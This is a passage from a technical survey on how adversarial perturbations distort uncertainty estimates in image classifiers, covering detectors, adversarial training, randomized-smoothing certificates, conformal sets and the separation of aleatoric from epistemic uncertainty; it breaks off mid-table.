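CLIP is a model that labels a picture by comparing it with short descriptions such as "This is a photo of a dog", so it can handle classes it was never trained to recognise. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran three strong attacks on it, each limited to changing a pixel by 1/255, or one brightness step. On most of the 16 datasets, all three attacks reduced both accuracy and entropy. A system that accepted only low-entropy predictions would therefore tend to favour the attacked pictures. The drop in entropy would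 be expected if 100-step attacks push most images well past the point of greatest disagreement.

The researchers' remedy treats CLIP's similarity scores as evidence for a Dirichlet distribution. If s is the similarity between a picture and the description of a class, on a scale from −1 to 1, the count for that class is

α = exp((s + 1)/0.07).

The relative sizes of the counts give the class probabilities, and their total shows how much evidence there is. The softmax function discards that total. Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on attacked pictures, both to match each picture to the right description and to make its Dirichlet distribution resemble that of the unaltered picture.

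Fine-tuning largely restored the expected order, with higher entropy on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Average accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 64.5% to 54.2%. An earlier fine-tuning method did about as well under attack (30.5%) but worse on clean pictures (49.9%). When Lu and colleagues matched softmax probabilities instead of Dirichlet distributions, clean accuracy was only 45%, which suggests that total evidence matters.

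The remedy did worse than some earlier methods on satellite images and pathology slides. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy on the satellite images was 2.3%, compared with 11.4% for one of those methods. Lu and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's poor representations of such images, which give fine-tuning little reliable structure to preserve.

The second objective rewards the model for giving an attacked picture the same evidence as the clean one. If it succeeded completely, the evidence would no longer reveal the attack, so the remedy is closer to the robustness that Kopetzki and colleagues want than to a warning system. The attacks in the evaluation also targeted the labels, so the evaluation doesn't show whether the restored uncertainty would withstand an attack on uncertainty itself.

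### Stability as a warning

A system can also test a prediction by altering the input slightly and running the model again. In October 2026, Kalita and Singh examined when this adds anything to softmax confidence. Their consistency score averages label stability and one minus the confidence deviation over six mild changes, including a 2° rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression.

On clean images, the consistency score was worse than softmax confidence at finding errors. For image networks with a frozen feature extractor, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. A label flips only if the logits move far enough to close the margin, and softmax confidence already reflects the margin. Consistency could therefore add information only if the logits of wrong predictions moved further than those of correct ones with the same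 margin. But among images with similar margins, the size of the movement predicted errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515.

Consistency is more useful when something has distorted the model's confidence. On images with added noise, the consistency score's AUROC for finding errors was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin's. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that depended on it tends to change. Combining consistency with confidence improved AUROC by 0.13 when the researchers had labelled examples of the same kind of noise, but by only 0.009 when they fitted the combination on clean images.

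The score also did well against attacks that aimed only to change the label. The table shows the chance that a random clean image gets a higher score than a random attacked one, averaged over 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Feature drift measures how far the six mild changes move the network's features, with the sign reversed so that less movement means a higher score.

| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
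|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Feature drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

As with CLIP, the attacked images usually had higher confidence than the clean ones. Treating unusually high confidence as the warning sign would change each AUROC in the first row to one minus its value, giving 0.977 at the largest budget. But an attacker could probably defeat that detector by stopping the attack sooner.

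### Testing a batch of inputs

The most recent version of the case for detection tests batches of inputs instead of single ones. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses two statistics, computed from the classifier's internal features, to test whether a batch comes from the same distribution as a reference set of clean inputs. One compares how widely the features spread across each set of images. The other compares how the features vary when random noise is added to each image 200 times.

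To set the threshold, the method pools both sets, shuffles them into new groups many times and recomputes the combined statistic each time. It flags the batch if the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, which limits false alarms to 5% when the batch comes from the clean distribution.

The first statistic squares the difference in spread, so features that are unusually close together count as much as features that are unusually far apart. The detector can therefore work even if attacks don't raise uncertainty, as long as they change the pattern of features. It also doesn't use the uncertainty estimate that the model gives users.

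The table gives the share of batches flagged when all 50 images in a batch had been altered to change their labels.

| Attack and model | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step gradient, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AutoAttack, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multi-step gradient, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
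| Multi-step gradient, vision transformer on ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Detection is much weaker when most of the batch is clean. With a budget of 8/255 and 10% of images attacked, the detector flagged 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. With 5% attacked, it flagged 15% of the smaller batches and 40% of the larger ones. With 2% attacked, it flagged 5% of the batches of 50, no more than the false-alarm rate.

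Larger batches help only up to a point, because the test also depends on the size of the reference set. If the reference set has n images and the batch has m, the effective sample size is nm/(n + m). With 100 reference images, a batch of 50 gives 33 and a batch of 1,000 gives only 91. If the share of attacked images halves, the test needs about four times the effective sample size to detect them, so an attacker who sends a few altered images among many ordinary ones is hard to catch.

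Harmless changes in the data can also set off the detector. When Zhou and colleagues tested it on new, unaltered photographs from a dataset designed to resemble CIFAR-10, one of the two statistics flagged 8% of batches and the other flagged 10%.

### An attacker who targets the warning

The main dispute is whether a warning still works when an attacker targets the warning itself. Kalita and Singh tested this with an attacker that tried both to make the label wrong and to keep the new prediction stable under the six mild changes. A weight sets the importance of stability.

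| Weight on stability | Labels changed, 4/255 | Detection AUROC, 4/255 | Labels changed, 8/255 | Detection AUROC, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

With the highest weight, attacked images looked more stable than clean ones, but more than 90% of the attacks failed to change the label, so the detector mostly missed failed attacks. The middle weight suits an attacker better because, at 8/255, it still changed 86% of labels and reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.67. Kalita and Singh tried only this type of attack, on four networks, and do not claim that the detector is robust.

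Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker full access to both the classifier and the detector. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the detector flagged 82% of batches of ten, down from 100%, but still flagged 99.8% of batches of 20. The attacker could suppress the spread of the features fairly easily but had more trouble hiding the response to noise. A detector that used only the spread of the features flagged just 19% of batches of ten.

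A different attack, which took 200 steps and kept each change as small as possible, reduced detection to 45% for batches of 50. These batches contained only attacked images, and mixing in clean ones would presumably have made detection harder. Zhou and colleagues also aimed the same kind of attack at a recent detector that judges images one at a time, and that detector caught none of the images altered to evade it.

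Evading the consistency check is hard because the attacker has to move an image across a decision boundary and also make its new label stable. A prediction-preserving attack does not have to cross a boundary, so an attacker who only wants to raise confidence in an existing mistake may not face this difficulty at all.

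## The case that the sensitivity can be trained away or bounded

Most of the networks attacked in these experiments were trained without altered inputs. Some researchers therefore see the sensitivity of uncertainty estimates as a defect of ordinary training that better training could fix. Others build systems for which they can calculate how far any attacker could shift the estimate.

### Why training against wrong labels might protect confidence

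Adversarial training alters each training image to make the network's error as large as possible within a limit on the size of the change, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. It is meant to keep the predicted label correct, but Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that it also protects the uncertainty estimate, so no special defence is needed.

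Their proof covers two classes, A and B, and assumes a dataset so large that only aleatoric uncertainty remains. Let z be the true probability that an input belongs to class A. Ordinary training minimises its loss when the network's probability for A equals z. In adversarial training, an attacker lowers the probability of whichever class is correct by an amount β, so the loss becomes

−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β),

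where α is the network's probability for A on the unaltered input. Setting the slope to zero gives the best α:

α = z − β(2z − 1).

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, α is 0.74, and the entropy is 0.83 bits instead of 0.47. Because the network is underconfident, an attacker must reduce its entropy by more to get it below a given threshold. Ledda and colleagues use a different argument for attacks that raise entropy. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so an attacker who can't flip the label can't raise the entropy to its maximum.

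The proof treats β as fixed while the network adjusts α, and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that real training may not, and offer the theory as a guide. A larger problem is that the theory has little bearing on prediction-preserving attacks. These can bring entropy close to its maximum without crossing the decision boundary, since a probability of 0.51 already gives 0.9997 bits. An underconfident network also starts closer to that point.

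The formula implies that adversarial training can reverse the ranking of two inputs by confidence, which the paper does not discuss. The formula is equivalent to α − ½ = (1 − 2β)(z − ½), so training moves each probability towards ½, by a larger fraction of its distance where β is larger. An input with z = 0.9 and β = 0.3 ends up at 0.66, while one with z = 0.8 and β = 0.1 ends up at 0.74. The network is then less confident about the easier input, even without an attack.

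### How robust classifiers behave under attack

Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, on 8,000 images per dataset. For each image, they searched for the change that lowered entropy most and the change that raised it most, and called the difference between the two entropies the uncertainty span. They limited the changes to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows six of the classifiers. The fourth column is positive when a network is underconfident.

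| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Accuracy under label attack | Accuracy minus confidence, no attack | Mean span (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 78.0% | 58.5% | 0.16 | 1.35 |
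| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 62.6% | 29.2% | 0.06 | 2.27 |

The maximum entropy is 2.30 nats for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 6.91 for ImageNet's thousand, so the spans cover roughly 15% to 40% of the range. One other CIFAR-10 network had a span of only 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues mark that figure as unreliable because the network's architecture is known to give attackers misleading gradients.

Resistance to label attacks poorly predicts resistance to uncertainty attacks. The WideResNet-28-10 kept more labels under attack than the ResNet-18, but its span was almost three times as large. The ResNet-18 was stable partly because its confidence was low on nearly every input, averaging about 0.47 even though it was right 86% of the time. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' robust probes had a similar problem, becoming less informative as they became more stable.

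None of the 23 classifiers had ordinary training, so these figures can't show how much adversarial training narrowed the span. In the journal version of the paper, Ledda and colleagues added a comparison of ordinary and adversarial training for models that label every pixel of a photograph. Out of a possible 3.04 nats, the mean span was 2.64 for the ordinary model and 0.25 for the adversarially trained one. The two models also had different architectures, so training may not account for all of the difference.

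They also tested whether entropy could still pick out unfamiliar images after an attacker lowered the entropy of only those images. For five of six robust networks, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from similar images of new classes fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, the WideResNet-28-10 in the table, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35. But this network was the best of the six at rejecting handwritten digits, where its AUROC fell only from 0.94 to 0.91.

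### Why other studies found less protection

Galil and El-Yaniv concluded in 2021 that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection. They based this on one network, an EfficientNetB0 trained with AdvProp, a method that uses altered images mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary ones. The table shows the area under its risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000, when the attacker had full access to the network.

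| Training | No attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69 | 292 | 553 | 558 |
| AdvProp | 73 | 145 | 570 | 574 |

The last column gives the area that would result if every wrong prediction had higher confidence than every correct one. At the larger budget, both networks were within 1% of that limit, so the test could not have shown whether one resisted the attack more than the other. At the smaller budget, the attack raised the area by 222 for the ordinary network and by only 71 for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore helped, but the benefit disappeared at a budget of little more than one brightness step.

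Galil and El-Yaniv suggested that training on their own kind of attack might work better, because ordinary adversarial training concentrates on changes large enough to flip a label. Obadinma and colleagues later tried something close to this by training networks only on changes that altered confidence and kept the label. Under the maximum miscalibration attack, this training lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 from about 0.61 to 0.504, while standard adversarial training lowered it to 0.431. Accuracy was 88% with no defence, 84.2% with the confidence-only training and 79.0% with standard adversarial training.

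On the German traffic signs, standard adversarial training reduced the ECE under attack from about 0.42 to 0.16 and lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. Three leaderboard networks for CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 0.21 to 0.25 under attack, but their ECE was already 0.14 to 0.19 without an attack, and they classified only 62% to 69% of images correctly. Obadinma and colleagues judged these three networks unsuitable where calibration matters.

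Compression scaling did best overall of the defences in these tests. It leaves the network unchanged and maps low confidence values into a narrow band of high ones, on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right. This lowered the ResNet-50's ECE under attack to 0.218 without reducing accuracy. But the mapping keeps predictions in the same order of confidence, so it can't correct a reversed ranking.

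In October 2025, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* reported that an adversarially trained network was less accurate than an undefended one under an attack designed to raise entropy. Both were Bayesian networks trained on handwritten digits, and the attack could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2.

| Training | No attack | Entropy attack | 50-step label attack |
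|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Standard adversarial | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| One-step attacks plus random noise | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Most of the adversarially trained network's deficit existed before the entropy attack, which lowered its accuracy by eight percentage points and the ordinary network's by seven. An accuracy of 0.87 is also low for handwritten digits, and adding random noise to the same kind of training restored it to 0.96, so the standard adversarial training may have been poorly tuned. On a wine-quality prediction task, adversarial training reduced the typical error under the entropy attack from 15.6 to 6.7, though training on a mixture of attacks reduced it to 1.1.

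The studies contradict one another less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things: the range of entropy, the order of predictions, calibration and accuracy. Keeping entropy within a narrow range doesn't keep predictions in the same order if their entropies start close together. Only two of the studies, one by Galil and El-Yaniv and the other by Obadinma and colleagues, required the predicted label to stay the same. In their tests, adversarial training gave partial protection that depended heavily on the attack budget and the dataset.

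### Training against a range of attacks

The Bayesian framework explains why a mixture of attacks might help. Standard adversarial training prepares a network for one worst-case change to each input, as if the defender knew exactly what the attacker would do. The Bayesian framework represents the attacker as a probability distribution over changes. Training averages the likelihood of each label over changes drawn from this distribution, then uses the result to compute the posterior over the network's weights. Standard adversarial training is the special case in which the distribution puts all its probability on a single change and the posterior puts all its probability on a single set of weights.

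The framework also allows a defence at prediction time. When an input may have been altered, the system considers which originals could have produced it and averages its predictions for them. The simplest version uses the training images as the candidate originals. On the digits, its accuracy was 0.81 under the 50-step label attack, the highest of all the methods, but only 0.89 without an attack. It also has to store the whole training set and search it for every prediction.

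One experiment resembled how people use uncertainty estimates. It mixed digits with pictures of clothing, which the network had not learned, and discarded the half of the images whose predictions had the highest entropy. The attacker tried to get the digits misclassified with high uncertainty and the clothing classified with low uncertainty. At every attack strength, training on a mixture of attacks gave higher accuracy on the remaining images than the prediction-time defence did. But the attacks in the test resembled those in training, and someone may find a stronger one, as Feng and colleagues did for earlier Bayesian networks.

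### Calculating a limit on confidence

A certificate avoids this problem because it holds for every change up to a given size, including those nobody has thought of. Randomized smoothing can produce one for large networks by adding random noise to an input many times, running the network on each noisy copy and combining the results. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) used the share of copies assigned to each class to certify the label. Each copy counts the same whether the network was 51% or 99% confident, so the certificate doesn't limit how much the confidence can change.

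In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Kumar, Levine and colleagues averaged the confidence over the noisy copies instead. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.25 per pixel value, the average confidence in a class is p = 0.80, and an attacker changes the image by a Euclidean length of at most R = 0.125.

The noisy copies of the altered image come from a cloud with the same shape, shifted by at most 0.125. Most of the two clouds overlap, so the average can't change much. The worst case is a network whose confidence is 1 on one side of a flat surface and 0 on the other, with the attacker moving the cloud straight across it. This gives

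Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) ≤ new average confidence ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Here Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84 and R/σ is 0.5. The limits are Φ(0.34) = 0.63 and Φ(1.34) = 0.91, so no change of that length can take the confidence outside the range from 0.63 to 0.91. The lower limit is above 0.5, which also guarantees the label.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed average, not the original network's confidence. Computing it also takes a lot of computation, since Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image. Even then, the guarantee holds only with 99.9% probability, because the average is an estimate. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that approximate confidence intervals can overstate the certified size when probabilities are extreme or samples are small. The paper uses exact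 intervals and divides the permitted chance of failure among the classes.

The certified changes are small, too. In a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of length 0.125 spread evenly over the image moves each value by about a twelfth of a brightness step. In the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, it moves each value by just over half a step. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, for which the limits in the example would be practically 0 and 1. More noise would tighten the limits but make the image harder to recognise.

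### Two guarantees that do not guarantee the order

Now take a second image, which the network gets wrong with an average confidence of 0.70. The same formula gives both ranges:

| Prediction | Confidence before | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.91 |
| Wrong | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

Both labels are safe and both ranges are valid. But the ranges overlap from 0.63 to 0.85, so the guarantees don't rule out an attack that lowers confidence in the correct prediction to 0.65 and raises confidence in the wrong one to 0.83. A system that accepted only predictions with confidence above 0.75 would then accept the wrong one and refer the correct one. Such an attack may not be possible on a particular network.

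If the attacker can alter both images, the order is guaranteed only when the values of Φ⁻¹(p) differ by more than 2R/σ. With a wrong prediction at 0.70, the correct one would need an average confidence above 0.94. Many pairs of right and wrong answers are closer together than that, and a ranking is most useful for those pairs.

Kumar and colleagues also derived narrower limits that account for how the confidence is distributed over the noisy copies. Suppose half the copies of the first image have a confidence of 0.9 and half 0.7, and for the second image the values are 0.8 and 0.6. Ignoring sampling error, the ranges shrink to 0.76–0.84 and 0.66–0.74, which no longer overlap. With 100,000 copies, sampling error would widen them until they almost touched. However, they tested only the lower limits in their experiments. A ranking guarantee also needs the upper limits, because they cap how confident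 a wrong prediction could become.

Obadinma and colleagues computed the lower limits for attacked images and found them much the same as for the originals, but the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell. Kumar and colleagues themselves warn that certified confidence may not reflect the chance of being right, since the method does not guarantee calibration.

### Limits on calibration error

Obadinma and colleagues mention that Emde and colleagues (2023) extended certified confidence to calibration by calculating the worst ECE an attacker could cause. The ranges in the table show how such a limit can arise. Suppose that out of ten predictions, eight are correct and resemble the first image, and two are wrong and resemble the second. The worst an attacker could do is lower all the correct ones to 0.63 and raise the wrong ones to 0.85, which gives an ECE of

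0.8 × (1 − 0.63) + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.47.

The ECE before the attack was 0.30. The calculation needs the correct labels, so it can certify performance on a test set but not on a new patient. It also requires the computation of smoothing every image in the set. Even a tight limit on ECE would not ensure a good ranking, because a well-calibrated model can still rank its predictions badly.

### Low confidence far from the data

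A different guarantee addresses the high confidence that ordinary ReLU networks can have far from their training data. Meinke and Hein, and later Bitterwolf and colleagues, worked on classifiers whose confidence on unfamiliar inputs is certain to be low. One way to achieve this is to combine the network with an explicit model of which inputs are familiar. Let r be the odds, according to that model, that an input is familiar, and let K be the number of classes. The combined classifier gives each class the probability

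(r × network's probability + 1/K) / (r + 1).

The network's probability can't exceed 1, so the confidence can't exceed (r + 1/K)/(r + 1). With ten classes (K = 10) and odds of 1 to 100 (r = 0.01), the limit is 0.11, barely above the 0.10 of a uniform guess. To extend this limit to altered inputs, one has to find the largest r that any permitted change could produce. This is feasible if the familiarity model is simple, such as a mixture of Gaussian distributions.

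The limit is useful only where the familiarity model is right. It is 0.55 at even odds and close to 1 when r is large. A simple model may rate a photograph of a house number as familiar because its colours and textures resemble those of the training photographs. The guarantee also doesn't constrain familiar inputs, so it doesn't help to separate right answers from wrong ones on those inputs.

### Sets of labels that stay valid

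Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by returning a set of labels instead of a single one. The designer runs the model on labelled examples held out from training and finds a threshold that about 90% of the true labels' scores exceed, with a small correction for the number of examples. For a new input, the model returns every label whose score passes the threshold. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the examples, the set contains the true label with at least 90% probability. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model will return large sets.

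An attack breaks the assumption that the new input comes from the same distribution, but smoothing can restore the guarantee. Suppose the scores are smoothed probabilities and the threshold is 0.30. With R/σ = 0.5 as before, an attacker can lower a score of 0.30 no further than Φ(−0.52 − 0.5) = 0.15. If the designer lowers the threshold to 0.15, any true label that would have been included at 0.30 without the attack is still included after it.

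Lowering the threshold makes the prediction sets larger, even when nobody has attacked the input. If the smoothed probabilities for four labels are 0.55, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, the original threshold returns one label and the lower one returns three. The method also requires many noisy copies of each input and of each example used to set the threshold.

The guarantee covers how often the sets contain the true label, averaged over all inputs, but an attacker can still change the size of a set. A hospital might treat a set with one label as a confident diagnosis and refer all other patients to a doctor. Suppose 20 of 100 patients get a single label, and 10 of the 100 sets miss the true diagnosis. The 90% guarantee would hold even if all 10 misses were among those 20 patients, and half of the apparently confident diagnoses would then be wrong.

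## Whether an uncertainty estimate rests on valid reasons

A valid reason for uncertainty is a property of the input, the task or the training data that makes an error more likely and that the uncertainty estimate responds to. Blur in a scan is a valid reason if the model makes more mistakes on blurred scans and its uncertainty rises because of the blur. Certificates and conformal sets limit how far an attacker can move an uncertainty estimate, or how often it misleads on average, but neither shows that the estimate rests on valid reasons.

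### Why good calibration is not enough

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 scans, half of them bright and half dark. The model is right on 95% of the bright scans and 75% of the dark ones, because the dark scans come from an old machine that also blurs fine detail. An uncertainty estimate based only on brightness could assign 95% confidence to every bright scan and 75% to every dark one. Its calibration error would be zero, and it would rank errors fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.70.

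But darkening a sharp scan would lower the model's confidence to 75%, although the model could read the scan as well as before, and brightening a blurred scan would raise it to 95%. If the darkness itself had hidden the tumours, brightness would have been a valid reason for confidence, and the calibration error and AUROC would have been the same.

Here the level of uncertainty is right, but the reason for it is wrong. Two simpler failures are uncertainty or confidence that has no good reason at all, and *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found both in language models. When a question had several valid answers, uncertainty scores rose even for correct answers, because the model spread its probability over the alternatives. When a question was ambiguous, the models picked one interpretation and answered it with apparent confidence, with lower uncertainty than for wrong answers to clear questions.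 A large enough test set of such questions will expose either problem. The brightness estimate, however, passes every test until brightness and blur no longer occur together, for instance when the hospital replaces the old machine.

One can also easily dismiss a valid reason by mistake. Schiller and colleagues describe a model that predicts house prices mainly from size. Its prediction for an unusually large house is uncertain because the training data contains few houses that big, yet size is still the best guide to the price. A feature that causes uncertainty therefore need not count against the prediction, although some earlier work assumed it should. To check that size is a valid reason, one could compare the model's errors on very large and ordinary houses, then add more large houses to the training data and see whether the errors and the uncertainty both shrink.

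### Ignorance or disagreement

Researchers disagree about what maximum epistemic uncertainty should mean. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, illustrate the dispute with a coin. Some hold that uncertainty is greatest under ignorance, when every degree of bias is equally plausible. Others hold that it is greatest when two confident hypotheses disagree, as when the coin is certain to land the same way every time but nobody knows which way.

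Mutual information, the usual measure, is consistent with the second view. In both cases the average prediction is 50% heads and the total entropy is 1 bit. If every bias is equally plausible, the expected entropy is 0.72 bits, and subtracting this from the total gives a mutual information of 0.28 bits. If the coin has either two heads or two tails, the expected entropy is zero, so mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum.

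Wimmer and colleagues propose that the two patterns come from different training situations, and they leave open which view is right. In their account, ensemble members disagree when the training data contain a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in training but not in later use. Only one rule connecting images to labels can be true, so if ensemble members learn conflicting rules, at least some have learned something spurious.

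They tested this on 10,000 handwritten digits grouped into three classes: 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. In one version, they coloured whole images red, green or blue according to class. In another, they added a single coloured pixel in the top left corner. They applied the shortcut to 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images and trained ensembles of three small networks. Then they tested the ensembles on ordinary zeros, a digit absent from the training data, and plotted the uncertainty of the 20% least confident predictions.

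With strong colour shortcuts, mutual information was close to its maximum for most of these predictions and aleatoric uncertainty was close to zero, meaning that each network was nearly certain but chose a different class. The single-pixel shortcut had a similar but weaker effect, and when every training image had the pixel, the networks began to agree again later in training. Without a shortcut, both kinds of uncertainty varied widely from image to image, and the networks disagreed completely on few images.

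The ensembles' accuracy on uncoloured digits from the three trained classes shows how much they relied on the colour shortcut. The figures are averages over three runs, taken at the end of training.

| Shortcut | None | 50% of images | 95% of images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image coloured | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| One coloured pixel | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

An accuracy of 0.41 is not far above the 0.33 expected from guessing, so the fully colour-trained ensemble's uncertainty about uncoloured digits was justified. The result for the ensemble trained without colour is more worrying. Zero is not one of its classes, so every answer it gives about a zero is wrong, yet its mutual information was only a weak warning of this. The zeros were equally unfamiliar to both ensembles, but the colouring of other images during training changed the estimate. The size of the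 estimate is therefore a poor measure of how unfamiliar an input is.

Wimmer and colleagues draw cautious conclusions. Contradictory data could also make networks disagree, though that should mostly raise aleatoric uncertainty. If every network learns the same shortcut, the networks won't disagree. The colour-trained ensemble would probably give a unanimous, confident and wrong answer for a red 7, which is when a warning matters most. With five networks instead of three, the colour effect remained strong and the pixel effect weakened. The experiments used tiny networks and artificial shortcuts, so they show that shortcuts can produce disagreement, but not how often disagreement in larger models comes from shortcuts.

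### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be told apart

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic affects what someone should do about it. If an object is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the model, the uncertainty is epistemic, and a person may be able to identify the object. If something is blocking the view, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and it makes more sense to take another picture than to ask a person. An estimate that confuses the two can lead to the wrong action even when it gives the correct probability of error.

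Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 19 uncertainty methods on ImageNet. Twelve of them give a distribution over predictions that can be split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve, so images that ranked high on one tended to rank high on the other. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

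Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet, so the models learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network and a score based on distance from the training data in feature space. However, they had tuned the distance score on the same type and strength of image corruption they tested it on, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one step stronger.

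In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) object that correlation is the wrong test, because two accurate scores must correlate if noisy images are the ones a model has learned least about. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, give a reason to expect this in language models. They found that the more ambiguous the distribution over the next word, the harder it is for a network to learn accurately.

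De Jong and colleagues instead changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. In one experiment, they trained on 1% to 100% of the data, which changes the uncertainty due to limited data but not the noise in the data. In the other, they randomly shuffled some of the labels, which adds noise without changing the images. Each score should correlate with the error rate only in the experiment that varies its kind of uncertainty. The table shows the size of the correlations for ensembles that split entropy in the usual way.

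| Ensemble | Epistemic, data size (ideal 1) | Epistemic, label noise (ideal 0) | Aleatoric, label noise (ideal 1) | Aleatoric, data size (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | 0.97 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 0.73 | above 0.9 | 0.98 | above 0.9 |

On ImageNet, the epistemic score behaved as epistemic uncertainty should, but the aleatoric score changed with the amount of training data, which aleatoric uncertainty should not do. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric score rose as the training data grew, perhaps because networks that have memorised a small training set make confident predictions on every input.

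Fine-tuning made the separation much worse. The three fine-tuned networks all started from the same pretrained weights, which probably limited how much their predictions could differ. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, also found that label noise affected epistemic scores, and that the two kinds of uncertainty were more entangled when training started from a pretrained model. Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained networks, which may partly explain their very high correlations. Many applied models are fine-tuned versions of larger ones, so the poorer separation is likely to be the relevant result in practice.

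Part of the problem is that the two parts add up to an entropy with a fixed maximum. If a model's estimate of an image's ambiguity reaches that maximum, its epistemic uncertainty has to be zero, however little the model has learned. De Jong and colleagues also measured averages over whole datasets, and a score that works well on average may still attribute the uncertainty about a particular image to the wrong source.

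### Evidence that counts nothing

The Dirichlet models that Kopetzki and colleagues attacked, which count evidence for each class, belong to a family called evidential or second-order models. They take less computation to run than an ensemble, but their training labels give only the class, not how much evidence the model should have.

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that the usual training losses give a model that reports its evidence as a count for each class no incentive to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. If each label is equally likely to be either of two classes, counts of 2 and 2 give an average loss of 0.833 nats, and counts of 200 and 200 give 0.694. The loss keeps falling towards 0.693 as the counts grow, so training pushes them up without limit, however few examples the model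 was trained on.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues extended the proof to a broader family of models. They also analysed a variant that computes the loss of the average prediction instead of the average loss. In this variant, counts of 2 and 2 give the same loss as counts of 200 and 200, so the amount of evidence is arbitrary.

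Most evidential models add a penalty for claiming too much evidence. This stops the counts from growing, but the strength of the penalty then decides how uncertain the model is. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what a large group of these models learn under ideal training. In the most common version, the count for each class is

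α = 1 + p/λ,

where p is the true probability of the class and λ is the weight of the penalty. For the coin toss, this gives:

| Penalty weight λ | Counts | Aleatoric uncertainty (bits) | Epistemic uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 and 6 | 0.94 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 51 and 51 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

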